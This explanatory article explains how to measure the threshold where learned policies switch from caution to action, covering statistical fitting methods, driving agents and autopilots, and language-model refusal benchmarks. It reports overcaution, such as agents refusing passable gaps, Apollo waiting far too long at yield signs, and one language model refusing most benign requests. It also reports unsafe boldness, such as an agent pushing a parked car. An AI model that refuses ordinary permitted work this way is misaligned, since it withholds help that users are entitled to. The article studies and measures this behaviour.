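# Locating the threshold between caution and action in learned policies

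## What a caution threshold is, and what a single rate leaves out

In control theory and machine learning, a policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Engineers can write a policy by hand, as they do for a thermostat, or they can train one on data, which produces a learned policy. Driving networks, robot controllers and language-model agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks) all use learned policies. People can seldom tell from a large network's weights how it will behave in a particular case, so they mostly find out by running it.

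In many situations, a learned policy can either carry out its task or respond cautiously, for example by stopping, waiting, refusing, asking or handing over. Too little caution leads to collisions or harmful answers, but too much also causes problems. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) points out that an extremely cautious autopilot may be safe but make poor use of the road and possibly cause deadlocks. Between the situations that clearly call for caution and those that clearly call for action, a policy normally switches from one to the other, and its threshold is the point where it switches.

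### A car at a gap, a model with a request

When a car has to pass between two parked cars, the free width between them is one input among many, and a tester can change it without changing the rest of the scene. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) did this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They tested each driving agent three times at each of twelve widths, from 3.64 m down to a fully closed corridor, and recorded whether it attempted the passage.

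An input sweep runs a policy at a series of values of one input, with everything else held fixed. It yields a response curve, which gives the probability of acting at each value. The threshold is the value at which that probability equals one half. For a deterministic policy, which always does the same thing in the same situation, the threshold is the value at which the policy switches. Bulat and colleagues fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the runs of TFv6, a learned agent that drives by camera, lidar and radar, and estimated its threshold at 2.82 m between the parked cars.

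Whether 2.82 m is too cautious depends on a second number, the reference threshold: the value at which the policy ought to switch. Bulat and colleagues counted a corridor as passable from 2.30 m upwards, which is the car's body width of 1.84 m plus an allowance for the mirrors and a safety margin on each side. The difference between the two numbers is the threshold offset:

threshold offset = measured threshold − reference threshold

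For TFv6, the offset is 2.82 − 2.30 = +0.52 m. The axis must be oriented so that higher values make acting more warranted. A positive offset then means the policy is over-cautious, and a negative offset means it acts where it should hold back.

The same terms apply to a language model given increasingly risky versions of a request. Acting means answering, and caution means refusing. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The benign version targets a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the "dual-use" version a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest biosecurity controls. The versions are meant to differ only in their target, although in one published set of three the design software named in the request also changes. Risk rises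 from the benign version to the dual-use one, so a tester has to read the versions in reverse order for a positive offset to keep its meaning.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) used a longer scale, with 300 requests at five levels of harm put to four models. Refusals made up 0.3% of responses at level 3 ("borderline") and 57% at level 4 ("likely harmful"), so the refusal rate crosses 50% between those levels. The crossing can't be located more precisely because the levels are ranked without defined distances between them, and because each level contains different requests, whereas a strict sweep would vary a single request.

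### One line through a surface

Real policies take in far more than one number. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, describes a policy as dividing the space of all situations into regions, one for each action. The decision boundary between acting and holding back is the set of points on the edge of both regions. With one input, the boundary is one or a few switching points. With two inputs it is typically a curve, and with more it is a surface. Pokou's theory concerns optimal policies, but the same description applies to any rule that assigns one action to each situation. If a policy behaves randomly, the points where it acts half the time serve as the boundary.

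An input sweep follows one straight line through this space, and the threshold is the point where the line crosses the surface. Suppose a car enters a gap whenever the gap is wider than 2.2 m plus 2 cm for every km/h of speed. Sweeping the width gives a threshold of 2.4 m at 10 km/h and 3.0 m at 40 km/h. Both results are correct, so a threshold means little unless the tester also states the values of the inputs that stayed fixed.

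The driving agent TFv6's threshold differed between scenes. When Bulat and colleagues varied the width of a gap between parked cars, the threshold was 2.82 m. In another scene, they narrowed a corridor between a vending machine and two street barriers from 3.06 m to 2.32 m, and TFv6 attempted the passage at every width, so it had no threshold in the tested range.

### Four shapes, one rate

A response curve can switch sharply, rise gradually, stay flat or switch several times. The table gives an invented example of each, showing four policies' probabilities of acting at ten evenly spaced inputs. The reference threshold lies between inputs 5 and 6, so a policy should hold back at inputs 1 to 5 and act at inputs 6 to 10.

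| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Expected share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sharp switch) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B (flat line) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| C (gradual rise) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 85% |
| D (several switches) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |

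All four policies act half the time. Policy A acts on exactly the upper five inputs and is perfect, with an offset of zero. Policy B tosses a coin at every input. A tester who reported only the rate of action or refusal would find no difference between them. A policy that acted on exactly the lower five inputs would also act half the time, but it would be wrong on every input.

Counting correct decisions separates A from B, but it loses the direction of the error. A policy that acts only on the upper three inputs is too cautious by two steps, and one that acts on the upper seven is too bold by two steps, yet both get eight inputs out of ten right. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a real pair of this kind on When2Call, a test of whether language models call a tool when they should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reached almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65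 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Either kind of rate also shifts with the mix of easy and hard cases in the test.

Gradual curves like C's are common in people. *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (2021) reports that pedestrians at mid-block crossings accept a 2-second gap in traffic 60% of the time and a 3-second gap 93% of the time. It also gives 2.75 seconds as the gap that half of pedestrians accept. But if 60% already accept a 2-second gap, the halfway point of that curve must be below 2 seconds. The 2.75-second figure may instead be the median of the gaps that people accepted, which also depends on the gaps the traffic offered.

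One explanation for the gradual rise is that nearby values are hard to tell apart. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, models a decision maker who must give up some payoff to distinguish neighbouring values more finely. Under fairly mild conditions, the best response is either to take the same action whatever the input or to follow an S-shaped curve. Learned policies can produce a gradual curve for simpler reasons, such as randomness in a model's choice of words or in a simulator's physics.

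Pooling can also make the average refusal rate rise smoothly, even if each request has a sharp switch, when the switches come at different places. Gondil's level 4 looks partly like this. Overall refusal there was 57%, but each model treated most requests in the study consistently. Only 32 to 38 of the 300 requests drew mixed responses from each of the two Claude models, and 75 did from GPT-5.2. Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and takes this as a sign of sharp transitions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each request came in three wordings, so with one response to each the rate could only be zero, a third, two thirds or one.

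A flat line has no threshold. Every input satisfies the definition for policy B, so the definition doesn't single any out. More often, a flat policy sits near zero or one. BridgeDrive, another agent in the parked-car test, attempted every width, including the closed corridor. Among the 19 language models in Weidener and colleagues' test, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Each risk version makes up a third of the prompts, so the model with the highest rate must have refused more than 80% of even the benign ones. Such a model has no threshold anywhere on that axis, and the only thing to report is the level of its line.

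A policy that switches between caution and action several times has several candidate thresholds. A logistic fit to policy D would still return one number, but it would mean little. In real policies, caution can also decrease over part of the range as the hazard grows. When Bulat and colleagues moved a vending machine and two waste bins progressively further towards the lane, TFv6 refused in 20 of 36 runs, starting at settings where nothing was in the lane. It passed cleanly in every run only at the deepest intrusion. The researchers suspect that the cluttered scene, rather than the intrusion, triggered the refusals.

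### Where the reference comes from

A threshold alone cannot show that a policy is over-cautious. HiP-AD, a six-camera driving agent, switched when the gap between the parked cars was 2.19 m, with a 95% interval from 1.95 to 2.35 m. Against the 2.30 m floor, its offset is −0.11 m, which is slightly bold if anything, though the interval includes 2.30 m. Against the bare body width of 1.84 m, the same threshold has an offset of +0.35 m, which is cautious. Calling a policy over-cautious therefore assumes a reference, stated or not, which can come from physics, costs or convention.

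Physical limits provide the firmest reference points. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a vehicle's braking and acceleration limits to work out the critical distances and speeds at which it can move from a careful approach to a safe crossing. These limits depend on the particular vehicle or person. In the doorway experiments of *Effectiveness of adults’ spontaneous exploration while perceiving affordances for squeezing through doorways*, the narrowest opening a participant could squeeze through ranged from 21.1 to 35.6 cm, so the experimenters subtracted each person's own limit from the door width before comparing participants' choices.

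The limit also depends on which manoeuvres are allowed. Shavit (2026), in *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions*, calculates that a car driving nose first into one particular parking bay can keep at most about 17 cm of clearance if it may change direction once, and at least 28 cm if it may do so twice. A driver who insists on 20 cm can therefore use the bay only if a second change of direction is allowed.

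When nothing is physically impossible, the payoffs of acting and holding back determine a reference threshold. Let u(t) be the payoff of acting minus the payoff of holding back when the input has the value t. If u is negative below some value and positive above it, a fully informed decision maker switches from holding back to acting at that value. Zhang's examples include a lender who weighs the chance of repayment and a physician who weighs the chance of disease. For a language-model agent, the same comparison gives a rule for when to hand a decision to a person.

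A convention is a line that someone declares. The mirror allowance and safety margin in the 2.30 m floor are conventions added to a physical measurement. The risk versions in *RefusalBench* follow official pathogen lists and biosafety levels, so if a regulator revised the lists, the reference would move even if the models stayed the same. For risky requests, there is often little besides convention to rely on. When conventions are stated, researchers can at least check how much they matter. Bulat and colleagues varied theirs and rescored the agents on whether they went and stopped in the right places. The two best and two worst agents kept their positions, while those in the middle changed order.

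### Switching and failing

A threshold marks where a policy's behaviour changes, but much of the testing literature looks for the boundary where the system starts to fail. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) uses "critical boundary estimation" for separating the inputs on which a system meets its specification from those on which it does not. In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) use "performance boundary" for the region where an automated vehicle's most challenging cases lie. Testers sometimes also call a failure boundary a "decision boundary", Pokou's term for the place where the action changes. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) notes that the two boundaries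 need not coincide, because whether an output is dangerous depends on the whole system and its surroundings.

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses "refusal threshold" in a second sense, for a statistic computed from the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses. This statistic describes the model's general readiness to refuse, not a point on an input axis.

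Shavit cites a 2008 psychology experiment by Ishak, Adolph and Lin on reaching through openings, which estimated one curve for how often people chose to try and another for how often they succeeded. Bulat and colleagues estimate similar curves for driving agents. Their commitment curve gives the probability that an agent attempts the passage, and their competence curve gives the probability that it gets through without contact. They call the halfway point of either curve a "failure boundary", but only the commitment curve gives a caution threshold.

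Between the parked cars, TFv6's commitment curve crosses one half at 2.82 m and its competence curve at 2.84 m. Its commitment threshold is half a metre wider than the 2.30 m floor, so by that standard the agent is too cautious. But it stops committing at almost exactly the width where it stops succeeding, so a version that entered narrower gaps with the same skill would hit more cars. BridgeDrive's competence curve crosses one half at 2.90 m, close to TFv6's, but that width is only a failure boundary. BridgeDrive has no caution threshold there, and it kept driving in the narrower corridors, in one case pushing a parked car 55 m down the road.

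## Estimating the threshold from a sweep of one input

The sweep that gave TFv6's threshold of 2.82 m follows the method of constant stimuli, which Friedrich Hegelmaier described in 1852. It became a standard tool of psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. The experimenter chooses a few stimulus levels in advance, presents each of them many times in random order, and records how often a person gives a certain response, such as "I see it". To find a caution threshold, a tester replaces the person with a policy and counts how often it acts.

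### Setting up the sweep

The tester first needs an axis along which to vary the input. A physical quantity, such as free width in metres, is best because the threshold offset is then also in metres. Requests to a language model have no such physical scale, although FLIPACT, a test for language-model agents, uses a rule to compute each case's position on its axis. Here, "acting" means attempting the task, as it does on a commitment curve.

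The tester holds everything fixed except the input being swept. That includes the approach speed, the starting position, the weather, the wording of the prompt and the policy's memory. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, a study of decision-making that includes experiments on rats, describes how the after-effects of earlier trials can look like random errors. Psychologists randomise the order of trials partly for this reason. A tester can do better by resetting the policy before each run.

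The test values should include at least one where the policy almost never acts, one where it almost always acts, and several in between. A tester who doesn't know even roughly where the policy switches can start with a coarse sweep, or let an algorithm choose each new value based on the results so far.

The number of runs needed at each input value depends on whether the policy or the simulator is random. If both are deterministic, one run is enough, because a second would give the same result. If either is random, a few runs are weak evidence of how often the policy acts. A policy that acts half the time will act in all of three runs with probability 1/8, and in all of five runs with probability 1/32.

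### Five gap widths

Suppose a tester runs a driving agent ten times at each of five gap widths, from 2.2 to 3.0 m in steps of 0.2 m, and it goes 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 times. The usual model for such counts is the logistic curve:

P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − x*)))

Here x is the width, x* is the threshold and β sets the slope. At x = x* the exponent is zero, so P(act) is one half. The curve is steepest there, rising by β/4 per metre. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, finds the x* and β that make the observed counts most probable.

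The threshold is 2.6 m, because the counts are symmetrical about that value. The agent goes as often at 2.8 m as it holds back at 2.4 m, and as often at 3.0 m as it holds back at 2.2 m.

For the slope, maximum likelihood requires that the sum of the goes, each multiplied by its distance from 2.6 m, is the same in the data and in the fit. In the data, the sum is

(−0.4 × 0) + (−0.2 × 2) + (0 × 5) + (0.2 × 8) + (0.4 × 10) = 5.2

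The fitted curve is also symmetrical, so the fitted value is 8P(3.0) + 4P(2.8) − 6. Setting this equal to the value from the data gives 2P(3.0) + P(2.8) = 2.8. The left side is 2.75 when β = 8 and 2.84 when β = 10, and the solution is β = 8.9 per metre.

| Gap width (m) | Goes out of 10 | Fitted P(act) | P(1 − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.027 |
| 2.4 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.124 |
| 2.6 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
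| 2.8 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.124 |
| 3.0 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.027 |

A rough check supports the slope. A logistic curve passing through exactly 8 goes in 10 at 2.8 m would have β = ln 4 / 0.2 = 6.9, and the unanimous results at the two outer widths raise the estimate above that.

Toxicologists face the same problem when they estimate the dose that kills half of a group of insects, and *Comparing lethal dose ratios using probit regression with arbitrary slopes* gives their formula for the standard error:

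SE(x*) = (1/β) √[1/Σnw + (x* − x̄)² / Σnw(x − x̄)²]

In this formula, n is the number of runs at a value, w is the weight of each run and x̄ is the weighted mean of the tested values. The toxicologists use a probit curve, which has almost the same shape as a logistic curve. For a logistic curve, w is P(1 − P), shown in the last column of the table, so a run near the threshold has about nine times the weight of a run at either end. In the example, x* equals x̄, so the second term is zero. The weights sum to 0.55 per round of five runs, or 5.5 over all ten rounds, so the standard error is 1/(8.9 × √5.5) = 0.048 m.

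The middle width alone is enough to check this. With ten runs at P = 0.5, the share has a standard error of 0.16. The curve rises there by 2.2 per metre, so the threshold would be known to within about 0.07 m. Including the other four widths reduces this to 0.05 m.

The 95% interval for the threshold (±1.96 standard errors) runs from 2.51 to 2.69 m. The offset from the 2.30 m floor that Bulat and colleagues used is +0.30 m (95% interval +0.21 to +0.39 m), so this agent is over-cautious by that standard. Fifty runs give a much less precise estimate of the slope, with a standard error of 2.3 per metre and a 95% interval from 4.3 to 13.4 per metre.

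A published result should include the threshold and slope, the interval for each, and the inputs that were held fixed. It should also include the raw counts, because several of the problems below are visible only in them.

### Lapses

People sometimes blink or press the wrong key. Psychologists call an error unrelated to the stimulus a lapse, and a single lapse can spoil a fit. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, show this with an observer who performs six blocks of 50 trials in a visual detection task. Until the last trial, the observer has made no mistakes at the highest stimulus level. If the observer then blinks and guesses wrongly, the fitted slope falls from 1.045 to 0.560. The original curve was close to 100% at that level, which made a miss almost impossible, and only flattening the whole curve can make the miss more plausible.

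The gap example changes in the same way, but by less. If the agent holds back in one of its ten runs at 3.0 m, the slope drops from 8.9 to 7.2 per metre and the threshold moves from 2.60 to 2.62 m.

The standard correction gives the curve a floor and a ceiling:

P(act) = γ + (1 − γ − κ) / (1 + exp(−β(x − x*)))

The lower lapse rate γ is the probability that the policy acts even when action is clearly unwarranted, and the upper lapse rate κ is the probability that it holds back even when action is clearly warranted. When Wichmann and Hill let the observer's lapse rate vary between 0 and 0.06, the estimated slope after the blink was 1.062, almost the same as before.

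The limit of 0.06 reflects how rarely psychologists expect an attentive person to lapse, but a policy may lapse more often. TFv6, for example, sometimes refused to drive on when its lane was empty. Letting the lapse rate vary may not remove the bias in the estimated threshold and slope. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins could not reproduce Wichmann and Hill's finding that it does. Both estimates remained biased in his simulations, especially when an adaptive method had chosen the stimulus levels. One of his remedies is to fit several curves at once with a single shared lapse rate, which suits a tester who has run the same policy through many sweeps.

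Another option is to measure the lapse rate directly with extra runs at a very wide gap, such as 5 m. These runs are useful because a refusal at the widest gap in the grid is not necessarily a lapse. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only if they persist at the curve's far ends, since errors on the easiest stimuli tested can also occur when the range of stimuli is too narrow.

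With lapses in the model, x* is the input at which P(act) is halfway between its floor and ceiling, so P(act) may not be 0.5 there. If κ is 0.2, γ is zero and β is 8.9, P(act) reaches 0.5 about 6 cm above x*. If κ exceeds 0.5, P(act) never reaches 0.5, although the fit still produces an x*.

### When the fitted number means little

Suppose the five counts are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. Any threshold between 2.6 and 2.8 m separates every refusal from every go, which statisticians call complete separation. A steeper curve always fits such data better, so β has no finite estimate. In the limit of infinite steepness, any threshold between those two widths fits equally well.

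Software may still print an answer. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) illustrates a milder form of the problem with a survey in which everyone who had paid a lake's annual fee had also visited the lake. An ordinary logistic regression gave the fee a coefficient of 15.98 with a standard error of 602.91 and a p-value of 0.98, so an analyst could easily conclude that the fee was irrelevant. A sweep with only one mixed width, such as 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, has the same problem, because the fitted threshold converges to 2.6 m while the slope grows without limit.

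A deterministic policy with a single switch always produces complete separation, while random data do so mainly in small samples. In 10,000 simulated trials of a drug with no effect, *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod (2024)* found complete separation in 18% of trials with 49 participants, 3.4% of those with 98 and none with 490. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* explains that Firth's correction always gives finite estimates because it adds a penalty to the likelihood. When a sweep is completely separated, however, the data give only a lower limit on the slope, and the exact estimate depends on the penalty. The data show only that the threshold lies between 2.6 and 2.8 m, and more runs within that range can narrow it.

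The opposite problem arises when the policy acts in fewer than half the trials at every gap tested. A logistic curve without lapses always crosses one half, so fitting one to counts of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 still gives a threshold of 3.13 m, which is 13 cm beyond the widest gap tested. The standard error of 0.17 m suggests an interval from 2.81 to 3.45 m. But the counts don't show that the policy would keep acting more often as gaps widen beyond 3.0 m, and its rate of action might level off at 30%.

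Even if the logistic shape holds, that interval is much too narrow. The threshold is a ratio with the slope in its denominator, and the slope is poorly known here. Fieller's method accounts for the uncertainty in the slope and gives an interval from 2.93 to about 6.6 m. *Ratios (2007)* shows that the Fieller limits become unbounded when the denominator is not significantly different from zero. In the original example, where the slope is well established, Fieller's interval of 2.49 to 2.71 m hardly differs from the simple one.

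The clinical study *Effective doses of propofol and oliceridine fumarate for painless hysteroscopy* estimated the dose of an anaesthetic that suffices for 95% of patients. The simple method gave an interval of 1.84 to 2.61 mg/kg, and Fieller's gave 2.02 to 8.31 mg/kg. The researchers chose the narrower interval, partly because 8.31 mg/kg far exceeds any dose a clinician would use. That is a good reason to doubt that the true dose is so high, but the data themselves barely limited the dose from above. Similarly, a tester whose policy has not reached one half by 3.0 m should report that result.

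Non-monotone results are harder to notice because the fitted curve can look reasonable. Counts of 4, 0, 5, 10 and 6 give a threshold of 2.6 m with a standard error of 0.10 m and a slope clearly above zero, even though the agent enters the narrowest gap in four runs out of ten and refuses the widest in four out of ten. *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) describes an overdispersion factor that can detect this problem. It compares the scatter of the observed shares around the curve with the scatter that independent runs would produce. With many large blocks of runs, the factor should be near 1. It is about 0.2 for the well-behaved counts in the original example and 2.9 for these. Isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls, avoids assuming an S-shape but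 smooths away a genuine reversal, which is immediately visible in a plot of the raw shares.

Randomness in the simulator can blur a sharp switch, just as pooling different requests can. If a policy switches at exactly 2.6 m but the gap it perceives varies by about 20 cm from run to run, the results will look much like the five-width example. The tester can check for this by using the same set of random seeds for the simulator at every width. If each seed gives a clean switch at its own width, the policy is sharp and the spread comes from the simulator.

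When this kind of variation affects whole blocks of runs, it also makes the usual intervals too narrow. Schütt and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary binomial model with a beta-binomial model. The binomial model assumes that runs at the same input value are independent and have the same probability of action, while the beta-binomial model lets that probability vary between blocks.

### Why response curves are gradual

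The traditional explanation for a gradual response curve is noise inside the decision maker. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling (2026)* simulates agents that perceive a difference in contrast with random error and then choose left or right. When the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the response curve is close to a step. At 0.9, the share of correct choices rises almost in a straight line. A bias in perception moves the curve sideways. In this account, the slope of the curve reflects how precisely an agent perceives the input, and its position reflects bias.

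In Zhang's costly-information account, the decision maker instead chooses how precise to be. With u(t) again the payoff of acting minus that of holding back, and all input values equally likely, the decision maker picks the response curve p(t) that maximises

∫ u(t) p(t) dt − λ ∫ p′(t)² / [p(t)(1 − p(t))] dt

The first integral is the average payoff. The second, known as the Fisher information, measures how quickly the choice probability changes between neighbouring values, and λ sets how strongly this change is penalised. The second integral is zero for a flat curve and infinite for a sudden jump. The best curve therefore rises gradually, even though this causes some mistakes near the switch.

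To find the shape of p(t), Zhang substitutes p = (1 + sin w)/2, which turns the problem into the motion of a pendulum without gravity. A force pushes the pendulum one way while acting is the worse choice and the other way once acting is better, and the pendulum must start and finish at rest. Unless it never moves, it swings in one direction, first speeding up and then slowing down. When the payoff of acting rises with t, p(t) is S-shaped, bending upwards until a single point and downwards after it. In *Modeling information acquisition* (2025), Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto derive conditions for an S-shape under a broader class of information costs. Their decision maker chooses between a safe action whose payoff is always zero and a risky one whose payoff is greater in higher states, which closely resembles the choice between caution and action.

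In Zhang's model, low stakes can produce what looks like lapses, without any blinking or inattention. Zhang simulated inputs from 0 to 1, with the payoffs switching at 0.5. For each of four reward levels, Zhang computed the best curve, drew 100 choices at each of 19 input values, and fitted a logistic curve with lapses. As the reward for a correct choice rose from 20 to 160, the fitted slope doubled from 7.8 to 15.8, both lapse rates fell from about 21% to 1%, and the threshold stayed at 0.50.

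Both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty in that simulation. If wrongly acting carries twice the penalty of wrongly holding back, Zhang's equations imply that the best curve reaches a one-half probability of acting above the point where acting becomes worthwhile, provided that the curve varies at all. With very high stakes, the decision maker acts only a third of the time at that point. A positive offset may therefore be the best response for a decision maker who cannot easily tell nearby values apart, and calling it over-caution assumes that the decision maker could have distinguished them more finely. However, the model describes an ideal chooser, and Zhang does not test it on neural networks.

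### Trained agents and the cooking time of soup

Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Chronocooked*, fitted such curves to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their task has no cautious option, but the measurement works the same way. In a small grid-world kitchen, the agent puts an onion in an oven, waits until the soup is ready, and carries it to one of two counters, one for soup that cooked for a short time and one for soup that cooked for a long time. The agent sees no clock. During training, the oven runs for only two durations, such as 4 and 12 time steps, and a correct delivery earns a reward of 1. In the test, the researchers vary the cooking time from 1 step to the long duration plus 4 steps and record how often the agent chooses the "long" counter.

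They repeated this for 14 pairs of training durations and three types of network, with four training runs for each model. Two types, the widely used LSTM and the CTRNN, which imitates biological neurons more closely, are recurrent, meaning they carry information from one time step to the next. The third, a convolutional network (CNN), has no memory. A run counted as a success if the share of "long" choices followed a rising logistic curve, or at least stayed below 0.2 up to the short duration and above 0.8 from the long duration onward.

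Of the CNN runs that learned to deliver soup, 8.3% succeeded. Among the runs that learned delivery with the other networks, the success rate was 75% for CTRNNs with 125 memory units and 93.8% for those with 256, compared with 100% and 97.9% for LSTMs of the same sizes. Networks with only eight memory units also had a 100% success rate, but just 16.7% of the CTRNN runs and 22.2% of the LSTM runs of that size had learned to deliver soup, so that rate comes from a small, selected group.

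The larger recurrent networks produced S-shaped curves, while the CNN's responses jumped from "short" to "long". Durations between the two trained ones have no correct answer, so there is no reference threshold. Pednekar and colleagues therefore compared the agents with people. In data from 148 experiments, people's thresholds follow the arithmetic mean of the two durations, and are at most about 90% of it when the durations are far apart. The agents' thresholds followed the geometric mean and stayed below about 1.2 times that mean. For training durations of 2 and 32 steps, the geometric mean is 8 and the arithmetic mean is 17, so the agents would switch to "long" before step 10, while a person following the human pattern would switch at around step 15. The researchers concluded that the agents' curves are shaped like human ones, but found no quantitative evidence of human-like timing.

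The curve's shape is weaker evidence than its position. Each share of "long" choices pools runs from eight to twelve starting positions, and the researchers also averaged the curves over training runs before computing the thresholds. As with pooled requests, abrupt switches at slightly different durations would average out to a gradual rise. Some sweeps also have very few informative points. For example, when the training durations are 6 and 8 steps, the only duration in between is 7.

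## When driving agents and robots go, and when they stop

Traffic engineers estimated such thresholds for human drivers long before anyone trained a neural network to drive. A driver waiting to turn into a busy road rejects short gaps in traffic and accepts a longer one. The critical gap is the shortest gap the driver would accept. Engineers can't observe it directly, because each turn reveals only one gap that was long enough and perhaps several that were too short, so they infer it from the rejected and accepted gaps, often with logistic or probit curves.

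Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, trace formal models of this choice back to the transport researcher Daganzo. In their own study of recordings made by Waymo's self-driving cars, human drivers who changed lanes ahead of the Waymo car left a median gap of 7.58 m, compared with 9.57 m ahead of a human-driven car. The difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds. They suggest that some drivers exploit the car's caution, in which case an over-cautious car loses road space as well as time. However, the data contain no rejected gaps, so they don't give a critical gap. Two of the figures are also hard to reconcile, because the median smallest distance during the lane change (12.10 m) is larger than the median distance at the moment of entry, when it should be smaller.

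### Calculating when an autopilot may go

For an automated car, a tester can calculate a reference threshold from the car's braking and acceleration. Li and colleagues divide each manoeuvre into a caution phase, in which the car approaches while remaining able to stop, and a progress phase, in which it goes. They describe the car with three functions:

- B(v) is the distance it needs to brake to a standstill from speed v.
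- T(v, x) is the time it needs to cover a distance x while accelerating from speed v.
- V(v, x) is the speed it has reached by then.

Suppose the car wants to merge onto a main road. It is x_e metres from the merging point and travelling at speed v_e. On the main road, another car is x_a metres from the merging point and may be driving at the speed limit v_L. A third car is x_f metres beyond the merging point. During the caution phase, B(v_e) must not exceed x_e. The car may go if the approaching car would still have room to brake when the merging car arrives:

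v_L × T(v_e, x_e) + B(v_L) ≤ x_a

It must also be able to stop behind the car ahead, even if that car is stationary:

B(V(v_e, x_e)) ≤ x_f

The distances at which both sides are equal make up a critical configuration, where an agent may switch from caution to progress. Li and colleagues start the open-source autopilot Apollo 17.3 m from the merging point, the distance it needs to stop from 10 m/s. Apollo can reach the merging point in about 1.6 s. In that time, an approaching car doing 80 km/h covers 35.6 m, and it needs another 59.5 m to brake, so the critical distance to that car is 95.1 m. Apollo would arrive at nearly 12 m/s and need 21.8 m to stop behind the car ahead.

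At a junction with a yield sign, the car must leave the crossing zone before the other car enters it. The zone is 24 m long in these tests, so the condition becomes v_L × T(v_e, x_e + 24) ≤ x_a. From a standstill, Apollo takes 5.4 s to cross, and the other car covers 120 m in that time.

The calculation assumes that the approaching car drives at the speed limit and doesn't slow down until the merge or crossing is over. Going at a somewhat shorter distance can still be safe if the other driver brakes earlier. Li and colleagues also apply a test that doesn't use a reference threshold. If a car goes at a certain pair of distances, it should also go when either distance is longer. A car that fails this test is either too cautious at the longer distance or too bold at the shorter one.

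### Four autopilots in 2024

Li and colleagues ran 14,506 test cases around such configurations on Apollo 8.0, Autoware.universe 1.0, and the autopilots bundled with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. The software dates from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The simulator gave the autopilots the other vehicles' positions directly, so the tests concern planning more than perception.

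The table gives Apollo's offsets, calculated from the published verdicts, for cases in which the car ahead was 200 m away. Each switch lies between two neighbouring test distances.

| Manoeuvre | Approach speed | Critical distance to approaching car | Apollo switched between | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0 m/s | 59.5 m | 85 and 90 m | +26 to +31 m |
| Merging | 5 m/s | 84.1 m | 85 and 90 m | +1 to +6 m |
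| Merging | 10 m/s | 95.1 m | 100 and 105 m | +5 to +10 m |
| Merging | 15 m/s | 103.3 m | 65 and 70 m, 85 and 90 m, 155 and 160 m | no single threshold |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 0 m/s | 120.0 m | 240 and 245 m | +120 to +125 m |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 5 m/s | 84.8 m | 220 and 225 m | +135 to +140 m |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 10 m/s | 73.9 m | 315 and 320 m | +241 to +246 m |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 15 m/s | 71.5 m | never, up to 320 m | above +248 m |

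When merging at 5 or 10 m/s, Apollo switched close to the physical limit, but at the yield sign it was extremely cautious. A car doing 80 km/h takes almost 11 s to cover 240 m, about twice as long as Apollo needed to cross from a standstill.

Despite this caution, Apollo broke a safety rule in 55% of its yield-sign cases. It often rolled into the crossing zone and waited there for the other car to pass, so both cars were in the zone at once. An offset measures only when a policy goes, so a policy with a large positive offset may still wait in an unsafe place.

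The three switches when merging at 15 m/s depend on how both cars behave. Li and colleagues counted a case as progress if the tested car reached the merging point before the other car, which an autopilot also drove. At every distance from 65 to 155 m, the tested car first stopped at the edge of the main road. If the other car was far enough away, it moved over within its lane and drove past. If it was closer, it had no time to move over, so it stopped and the tested car went first. A tester who wants the threshold of one policy therefore has to control what the other road users do.

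At traffic lights, Apollo was too bold from a standstill and too cautious at 5 m/s. Each test began when the light turned yellow, 5 s before the cross traffic got a green light. From a standstill, Apollo always went, though it needed 5.4 s to clear the junction. At 5 m/s, it needed only about 3.8 s but always stopped, even with a clear road ahead.

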